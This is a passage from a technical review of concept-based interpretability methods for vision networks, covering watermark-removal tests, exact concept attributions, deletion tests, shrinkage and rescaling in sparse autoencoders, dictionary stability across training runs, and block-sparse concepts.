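A more convincing test is to plant a concept that the network certainly uses and see whether the method can find and remove it. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish bishops, knights and rooks. They added a watermark, the word "rook", to the corner of half the training images of rooks. The network reached 93% accuracy on unmarked test images, but when they added the watermark to every test image, it classified every piece as a rook and accuracy fell to 34%.

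With six directions, EDDP found a watermark detector with an IoU of 0.85. The detector's signal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction computed from labels. The sensitivity was 1 for "rook" and −1 for the other two pieces.

Wherever the detector fired, the researchers then subtracted enough of the signal vector to lower the reading to the average for unmarked patches. They did not retrain the network.

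| | Unmarked images | Marked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| After removing the watermark's signal | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Random directions in place of the signal vector brought no improvement in nine of ten trials, and a gain of 15 percentage points in the other. The decoding direction brought no improvement either, which is the clearest practical evidence that reading and writing directions differ. (All these trials used the same step size, so a step tuned to the decoding direction might have done better.)

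Unlike the sensitivity scores, this experiment has a known cause, a measured effect on accuracy and a control. It establishes that a signal vector can represent something the network relies on. However, the correction recovers only about half of the lost accuracy, and it lowers accuracy on unmarked rooks from 92% to 82%. The researchers also knew to look for a watermark. A user who did not would have to recognise it among the detectors, and a large network may have hundreds of them.

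### A deepfake detector's vocabulary

Outside such a toy setting, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (*Why Fake?*, 2026) applied EDDP to a network that distinguishes real face videos from manipulated ones. They learned 16 concepts and named them after parts of the face, such as "fake mouth" and "real eyes".

The detectors for the forehead and the background were active in nearly every image, but pushing embeddings along their directions barely changed the output. Another detector was never active on any image, yet its direction had a sensitivity of 0.98 for "real". A push can move embeddings to places that no photograph reaches, so checking whether a concept plays a part in actual predictions requires measuring coverage as well as sensitivity.

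Vanian and colleagues also transplanted concepts between images. They moved one image's embeddings to the point that lies on every detector's decision boundary, then added the other image's concept signals. The network's prediction for the hybrid matched its prediction for the second image in 87.34% of cases. In another test, adding and removing selected concepts corrected the prediction for 99.8% of misclassified images.

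Both figures need a baseline. About 78% of the images in the dataset are fake, so two random images have the same label about 66% of the time, and the paper doesn't say how the pairs were chosen. Roughly 25 dimensions account for over 90% of the variation in the layer, so transplanting 16 signals may carry over much of the embedding, whatever the concepts mean. Transplanting along 16 random directions would have been a useful control. For the corrections, it would have been useful to test random pushes of equal strength, since a network with two classes may be easy to flip.

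### Building the concepts into the network

All these methods explain an already trained network, so their explanations are approximate. In the baseball-field example, EDDP splits the class logit of 19.7 into contributions from each concept and leaves only 0.28 unexplained. But it needs a correction term for imperfect training, and that term reverses the sign of several concepts' contributions, including those of "sky", "wall" and "train".

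*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximation by making the concepts part of the computation. A sparse autoencoder between two of the model's layers rebuilds each patch embedding from at most 8, 16 or 32 active concepts. The upper layers receive only the rebuilt embeddings, so any information that affects the prediction has to pass through the concepts.

The other layers are *B-cos* layers, which have no bias terms and multiply their input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying these matrices together gives one matrix for the upper part, so each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. For one picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3% accuracy compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder.

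An exact sum of contributions doesn't show what the output would be if a concept were absent, because removing the concept would also change the matrix. Consider one B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), whose output is the inner product of weights and input, multiplied by the cosine between them. For the input (3, 4), the cosine is 1, and the output of 5 splits into contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to 0 lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than the 3.2 attributed to that input.

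Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing concepts in order of importance and recording how fast the logit and the accuracy fell. Ranking concepts by FaCT's contributions produced steeper drops than ranking them by two standard estimates of importance, so they identified the important concepts better. In one early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. FaCT's ranking still produced steeper drops when the researchers protected that set from deletion, but concepts that contribute to every decision may do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

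FaCT provides the strongest guarantee in this literature that a network uses its concepts, but only for its own model. UIBE, CBE and EDDP address the problem of explaining an ordinary ResNet18 that is already deployed, which FaCT can't do.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Several papers from 2026 use similar tests. Deletion checks whether the prediction needs the top concepts, and insertion checks whether those concepts are enough to produce it. *ConEx* (2026) reports both kinds of score for four methods of finding concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a control that keeps or removes the same number of random concepts. It draws these from the concepts that contribute positively to the prediction, which makes the control harder to outperform.

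A deletion test is informative only if the network has to recompute its output. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) defines a class score as a sum of concept contributions, subtracts the largest ones and treats the drop as evidence of causal reliance. But the drop equals the subtracted contributions by definition. It is also measured on the score that the method reconstructs from concepts, not on CLIP's original score.

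Deleting one concept at a time can miss redundant ones. If either "runway" or "airplane" is enough for the network to predict "airport", removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. To address this, Canizales (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, searches for minimal sets of concepts that jointly affect the network's behavior, using erasure to check each set's effect. Average faithfulness scores can also hide differences between concepts. For medical images, *ConceptSMILE* (2026) found that faithfulness depended strongly on the concept, and recommends auditing each one separately.

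*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that how accurately a model identifies concepts is separate from how much it uses them. It measures the share of a model's output effect that passes through active concepts. On bird pictures, this share was 41.6% for a concept bottleneck model and 91.3% for a design in which absent concepts contribute nothing, although the two identified concepts about equally accurately. Like FaCT, the second design changes how the model computes its output, so the result doesn't show how much of an unmodified classifier's output depends on a concept basis learned afterwards.

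## The scale problem in dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of model that FaCT inserts between two layers, also learns concept directions without labels. Unlike UIBE, it must rebuild each embedding from the concepts it detects. The basic version computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}.$$

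The entries of $f$ are the *codes*. They can't be negative, but unlike a detector's confidences they have no upper limit. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a *dictionary vector*, and a code of 3 for "sky" adds three times the sky vector to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Most dictionaries have many more vectors than the layer has channels. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most codes at zero.

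### What reconstruction fixes and what it leaves free

With a fixed dictionary, an autoencoder can't achieve a low reconstruction error if its codes are all far too small for the embedding. Suppose an embedding is (3, 4) and two unit dictionary vectors lie along the axes, so the correct codes are 3 and 4. Multiplying both codes by 0.35, as in the rescaling test on detectors, doesn't change each code's share of their sum, but it raises the squared error from 0 to 10.6.

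Squared reconstruction error gives larger embeddings more weight, which is a problem when embeddings differ greatly in size. In experiments on DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) singles out patches whose embeddings are more than ten times as long as the median. At the same relative error, an embedding ten times as long contributes 100 times as much to the squared error, so a few such patches can dominate training.

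In an appendix to the EDDP paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues match the parts of their method to those of an autoencoder. The names are reversed, since the autoencoder's encoder, which reads concepts, corresponds to EDDP's decoding directions, and its decoder, which writes them, corresponds to EDDP's encoding directions. The autoencoder's ReLU acts as a threshold, so a code is positive only when the reading is high enough. EDDP has no reconstruction loss, and it uses a sigmoid instead of a ReLU and makes the confidences sparse, whereas an autoencoder makes the amounts sparse.

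The comparison in that appendix is purely conceptual. The paper reports no experiment with a sparse autoencoder, so it gives no evidence about which approach finds better concepts.

Reconstruction also doesn't determine how scale is divided between the codes and the dictionary vectors. Dividing every code by 100 and making every dictionary vector 100 times as long gives exactly the same reconstruction with the same active codes. In the example above, the L1 norm falls from 7 to 0.07. Training could keep reducing the penalty this way without making the codes sparser. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in preventing this by fixing the length of every dictionary vector at 1.

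*Aligned Training* (2026) describes the same freedom with an *alignment score*, the inner product of a concept's encoder row and its dictionary vector. Multiplying one vector by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the score unchanged. If a single concept reconstructs an embedding perfectly, the score must be 1, so reconstruction determines the product of the two lengths but not either length separately.

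Some autoencoders keep only the largest codes instead of using an L1 penalty, so their training objective does not favour smaller codes. The lengths of the dictionary vectors still affect which codes are largest. A code of 2 on a vector of length 3 contributes 6 units to the reconstruction, but a code of 4 on a vector of length 1 ranks above it while contributing only 4. The DINOv2 experiments use an autoencoder of this type and normalise the dictionary vectors only at initialisation, so the lengths can become unequal during training.

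### Why the L1 penalty makes codes too small

Fixing the lengths does not remove the second fault, which researchers call *shrinkage* or *feature suppression*. Take one dictionary vector of length 1 and an embedding that extends a distance $x$ along it. The best code $a$ minimises

$$(x - a)^2 + \lambda a.$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(x - a) + \lambda$, to zero gives $a = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best code is 0. The penalty thus subtracts the same amount from every active code, however strong the concept is. With $\lambda = 0.4$:

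| Correct code | Code with the penalty | Factor needed to repair it | After multiplying by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.375 |
| 0.15 | 0 | none | 0 |

Multiplying both active codes by the same factor cannot correct them, because the error also changes their ratio. The first code should be twice the second but is now 2.7 times as large, so weak concepts look less important than they are.

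Adding 0.2 back to each active code would work here, but only because the example has one vector. If two vectors with cosine similarity $\rho$ are both active, each code is too small by $\frac{\lambda/2}{1+\rho}$. For $\lambda = 0.4$, the shortfall is 0.13 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.4 when $\rho = -0.5$. The right correction therefore depends on which other concepts are active.

In *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the constant bias and looked for it in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five of its six layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original activations. They then froze the encoder, gave each dictionary vector its own scaling factor, and trained those factors without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by 6% and undid 16% of the damage that the reconstructions caused to the model's predictions. Retraining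 the dictionary vectors as well raised these improvements to 9% and 24%.

Their theory also predicted that how often a feature fires would not affect how much it shrinks, but features that fired more often needed larger scaling factors (correlation 0.79). The simple derivation therefore explains why shrinkage occurs but doesn't predict its size for each feature in a real dictionary.

### Rescaling the reconstruction as a diagnostic

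A dictionary that lacks some concepts can produce reconstructions that are too short, even if it gets the rest exactly right. An unbiased reconstruction that captures 80% of an embedding's squared length is $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ times as long as the embedding. Wright and Sharkey's ratios could therefore arise without any shrinkage. Their fine-tuning is better evidence of shrinkage, because it raised the ratios to between 0.92 and 0.98 in the same five layers without changing which codes were active.

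Rajamanoharan and colleagues separate the two causes by asking how much one should rescale the reconstructions to minimise the error. The best factor is $1/\gamma$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat{x}\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{x} \cdot x\big]}.$$

If $\gamma = 1$, multiplying every code by a common factor would not reduce the error. A value below 1 indicates shrinkage. If correct codes of 1.0 and 0.5 are equally common and the penalty lowers them to 0.8 and 0.3, then $\gamma = 0.365/0.475 \approx 0.77$. Multiplying by $1/\gamma \approx 1.30$ gives 1.04 and 0.39. The average squared error falls by 83%, but the strong code is now too large and the weak one is still too small.

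After this correction, $\gamma$ is exactly 1, even though both codes are wrong. $\gamma$ measures the average bias well, but it can't show whether each concept has the right strength.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was below 1 for ordinary autoencoders on a one-layer language model, and that it fell further as the penalty grew. The size of the bias also depends on the model. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses the same diagnostic on models trained on board games and reports $\gamma$ values around 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello.

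### Separating selection from size

The penalty is useful for choosing which codes should be active, but harmful for estimating their size. *Gated* autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, split the two jobs:

$$f = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{gate} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{mag}).$$

The gate $\pi_{gate}$ switches each code on or off, and $\pi_{mag}$ sets its size. Both use the same encoder directions, but with different lengths and biases. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so shrinking the gate's value from 0.5 to 0.3 doesn't change the code's size, but a weak concept is still lost if its gate value falls to zero.

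In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders had $\gamma$ close to 1 and typically needed about half as many active codes for comparable reconstructions. Correcting the scale accounted for only a small part of this gain. When the researchers froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each code, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap to the gated version remained. The penalty had apparently also made the directions worse, which rescaling cannot fix.

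It is less clear that gating gives more understandable concepts. Raters who didn't know which method had produced each feature rated its interpretability on a scale from 0 to 2. Gated features averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Gating has since become a common baseline, according to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

Another repair drops the penalty and fixes the number of active codes. *TopK* autoencoders keep the $k$ largest codes for each embedding. *BatchTopK* autoencoders keep an average of $k$ per embedding across a batch, so a complicated patch can use more codes than a plain one. A third option, *JumpReLU*, sets codes below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

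One can also use the L1 penalty to select the active codes, then refit their sizes without it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) froze the choice of active codes in trained autoencoders and re-optimised only their sizes for each input. For an L1 autoencoder, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and made the codes nearly a quarter larger on average. For a TopK autoencoder, refitting also reduced the error somewhat, but the average code size stayed the same.

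Refitting chooses new sizes for every input, whereas the gated study learned one scale and one offset per code. This extra flexibility lets refitting also correct encoder errors unrelated to shrinkage, so the 91% is compatible with the small gain from rescaling in the gated study. The one-sided increase in the codes is therefore better evidence of shrinkage than the 91%.

### Tests on vision models

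Vision researchers have adopted all of these repairs. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), for example, uses a gated autoencoder to describe radiology images. In the comparisons from 2025 and 2026, methods without an L1 penalty generally do better, though by very different amounts.

*D-Scope* (2026) compares three autoencoders on a diffusion transformer, a model that generates images. The comparison is unusually fair at layer 14, where the three happened to have almost the same number of active codes. The L1 version left 6.5% of the variance unexplained with 66 active codes on average, JumpReLU left 3.9% with 63, and TopK left 2.8% with 64. TopK also used 66% of its dictionary, compared with 9% for L1 and 4% for JumpReLU. The L1 penalty clearly worsens reconstruction here, but we can't tell from explained variance how much of the extra error comes from shrinkage and how much from poor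 directions.

The difference is smaller in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). With a strong L1 penalty, 91% of the codes were inactive and 15.4% of the variance was unexplained. For TopK with $k = 64$, the figures were 93.5% and 13.8%.

The paper also reports the cosine similarity between embeddings and reconstructions, which ignores length, so the scale error can be roughly estimated. For a single embedding with cosine $c$, rescaling the reconstruction to the best possible length leaves a share $1 - c^2$ unexplained. The reported cosines give minimums of 12.4% for L1 and 13.5% for TopK. Rescaling could therefore remove about 3 percentage points of the L1 error but almost none of TopK's, as expected from shrinkage. This estimate is only suggestive because it applies a formula for single embeddings to averages.

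Fixing the number of active codes doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), BatchTopK autoencoders with 20 active codes explained between 67% and 77% of the variance in four layers of a large CLIP model. Making the dictionary 64 times as large raised the explained variance from 67.2% to 76.8% at layer 23 but lowered it from 74.7% to 73.5% at layer 11.

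The paper's test-time rule could also bring shrinkage back. Because there may be no batch at test time, the paper replaces the batch rule with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - t)$, where $z$ is the code before selection and $t$ is a learned threshold. Taken literally, this formula subtracts $t$ from every active code, which is the same constant bias that the L1 penalty causes. The formula may be shorthand for JumpReLU, which applies the threshold without the subtraction, so anyone comparing code strengths would need to check the implementation.

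### Codes that sum to 1

Some recent methods normalise the codes again, as UIBE does with its confidences. The codes then always sum to 1, so an L1 penalty is pointless, which removes that source of shrinkage. But a normalised code is only a share of the total, so any information about the total has to come from elsewhere.

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) normalises scores with *sparsemax*, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is chosen so that the results add up to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 and the results are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The autoencoder then sums learned *value vectors*, weighted by these codes. It is trained on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty and no fixed $k$.

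The value vectors can have any length, so training can restore the typical scale of the embeddings, but restoring the scale of each one is harder. Suppose the value vectors for "car" and "red" are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Codes of 0.5 each rebuild the embedding (2, 2), but no codes that sum to 1 can rebuild the shorter embedding (1, 1). The dictionary would need a filler vector at (0, 0), with codes of 0.25 for "car", 0.25 for "red" and 0.5 for the filler. The filler would then have the largest code, though it represents no visual concept.

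In Wang and colleagues' formula, the number of active concepts also depends on the embedding's length, although they describe this number as reflecting the complexity of the input. The scores are proportional to the embedding, so making it ten times as long turns the scores above into 10, 8 and 1, and sparsemax returns 1, 0 and 0.

A supplementary comparison suggests that the value vectors have roughly the right overall scale. The last column is the minimum $1 - c^2$ from the previous estimate.

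| Autoencoder | Unexplained variance | Cosine similarity | Minimum for that cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 9.8% | 0.953 | 9.2% |
| TopK | 16.9% | 0.925 | 14.4% |
| BatchTopK | 27.8% | 0.904 | 18.3% |
| Sparsemax | 12.9% | 0.934 | 12.8% |

Sparsemax is almost at its minimum. But BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, is the furthest above its minimum, so a large gap can have causes other than shrinkage. The L1 autoencoder also has the lowest error of the four. It uses more codes than sparsemax, but I can't tell how many more because the sparsity figures don't fit the rest of the paper. Keeping 32 of 49,152 codes would leave 99.9% inactive, whereas the comparison lists 96.6% for TopK. Perhaps the dictionary in the comparison was smaller.

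Wang and colleagues also tested how well CLIP could classify ImageNet images from the reconstructions. With all concepts, accuracy was 65.1% for sparsemax and 63.7% for the L1 autoencoder, compared with 67.3% for the original embeddings. With only the most frequent concept for each class, accuracy was 10.9% for sparsemax and 3.1% for the L1 autoencoder. Sparsemax therefore seems to concentrate more class information in single concepts. This is useful for explanations, but it doesn't show that a code measures how strongly a concept is present.

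GRACE, a method from Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, discards scale deliberately. It starts from a vocabulary of words and computes the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and each word's embedding. A small network adjusts these similarities, and a softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. To make the weights sparse, GRACE assumes that they come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over lists of shares. Up to a constant, the resulting penalty for one image is

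$$(1 - \omega)\sum_k \log(w_k + \epsilon),$$

where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The penalty is lowest when most weights are close to zero, and a smaller $\omega$ strengthens it.

None of GRACE's losses restores the original length. One requires each reconstruction to match its own image better than it matches other images, and another preserves the similarities between pairs of images, but both use embeddings scaled to length 1. As in FLINT, adding the same constant to all of the softmax's inputs also doesn't change its output. At a temperature of 0.1, adjusted similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do adjusted similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. An image with weak evidence for every concept can therefore get the same confident-looking explanation as one with strong evidence, much like the unassigned patches in UIBE.

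Lost length matters less for CLIP's own tasks because CLIP compares embeddings by cosine. On ImageNet, GRACE's reconstructions gave 48.0% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for the original embeddings and 42.9% for SpLiCE, an earlier method that reconstructs each embedding separately with an L1 penalty. The drop from 61.9% must come from errors in direction. Shrinkage can cause these errors too. For example, reducing codes of 1.0 and 0.5 on perpendicular vectors to 0.8 and 0.3 rotates the reconstruction by 6 degrees, and scaling it back to length 1 doesn't correct its direction.

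Normalised weights also complicate experiments that remove a concept. When Peirone and colleagues delete one, they rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The measured effect then combines the loss of one concept with an increase in the weights of all the others.

### Whether another training run finds the same dictionary

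Even with correct scales, a dictionary is hard to trust if retraining it with a different random seed gives different concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) tests this on two vision models (CLIP and DINOv2) and two small language models. It matches the vectors of two dictionaries one to one and measures the average cosine similarity between matched vectors and the correlation between their codes.

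They suspected that the encoder was part of the problem, because it has to predict all codes in a single pass. In synthetic data with 3,072 known vectors, TopK recovered the dictionary almost perfectly but explained only 81% of the variance. Optimising the codes separately for each input, with the same dictionary, raised this to 92%. Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. For each input, it finds codes with an L1 penalty, refits the active ones without the penalty to undo the shrinkage it causes, and updates the dictionary. It also penalises pairs of very similar vectors that are active together.

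Across the four models, ConSDL's average similarity between runs was 0.84 for the vectors and 0.78 for the codes. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six autoencoders, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best autoencoder on each measure. On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 vectors had a similarity above 0.7 across runs, compared with about 4,000 for an L1 autoencoder.

An ablation on CLIP shows how refitting affects stability:

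| Version | Similarity of vectors | Correlation of codes | Duplicate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes optimised for each input | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 |
| With both (ConSDL) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 |

On CLIP, refitting raised explained variance from 87% to 92% but barely changed stability. It had a much larger effect on Pythia-160M, a language model, where similarity between runs was 0.84 with refitting and 0.29 without it. Without refitting, 9,767 vectors were also never active. Shrinkage can therefore damage the dictionary itself, though CLIP seems much less vulnerable.

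The full method looks less stable than refitting alone because duplicates inflate the stability score for refitting alone. A dictionary with thousands of near-copies is easy to match with another like it. After Choi and colleagues removed duplicates, the advantage of refitting alone shrank.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without matching the true one. In synthetic data with 12,288 known vectors, TopK explained 40% of the variance even when its vectors had an average similarity of only 0.18 to the true ones, close to what random vectors would score. Across the synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated strongly (0.90) with recovery of the true dictionary, so low agreement is a useful warning sign in real models, where the true dictionary is unknown. High agreement doesn't guarantee recovery, however, because two runs can learn the same wrong dictionary.

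Greater stability didn't clearly make single concepts more informative either. When Choi and colleagues predicted image classes from CLIP's single most useful code, ConSDL scored 0.52 and the best autoencoder scored 0.49. With five codes from DINOv2, ConSDL scored 0.50 and the best autoencoder scored 0.54.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

All of these dictionaries rely on the assumption that each concept has one direction and varies only in strength, but some concepts vary in other ways. The orientation of a curve, for example, changes continuously and returns to its starting point, so a network might represent it as a circle in a plane. A dictionary of single directions would have to cover the circle with several vectors, each for a narrow range of angles.

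*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups dictionary vectors into *blocks* and makes the blocks sparse instead of the individual codes. A block's code is a vector of a few numbers. Its length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position within the concept, such as the angle of a curve. The numbers can be negative, so the vector can reach every point on a circle.

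The first tests used synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Block-sparse dictionaries recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, while TopK recovered about 53% because it scattered each shape over many vectors. The method assumes that data have this structure, so it was likely to succeed here. The results on real networks are more informative. On DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and typical concepts had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, neurons that earlier researchers had described as separate curve detectors all read from one continuous curve.

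The scale problem returns in one of the three versions that Fel and colleagues tested. It multiplies each block's code $z$ by

$$\max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|z\|},\; 0\Big),$$

which shortens every active block by the same amount, $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, the code (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), so its length falls from 5 to 4. The position within the concept survives, but the strength has the same constant bias as an L1 code. The other two versions keep a fixed number of the longest blocks and avoid this bias.

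ConSDL's results fit either view of what a concept is. An L1 autoencoder had one vector for "beer bottle", while ConSDL had five, including vectors for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The five had pairwise cosines of about 0.5 and were active on partly different images. Choi and colleagues interpret them as finer concepts, but they could also be different positions within one block. The vectors recur across training runs, but they would also recur if ConSDL divided one block the same way each time. Choi and colleagues did not compare ConSDL with block-sparse dictionaries, so their experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.
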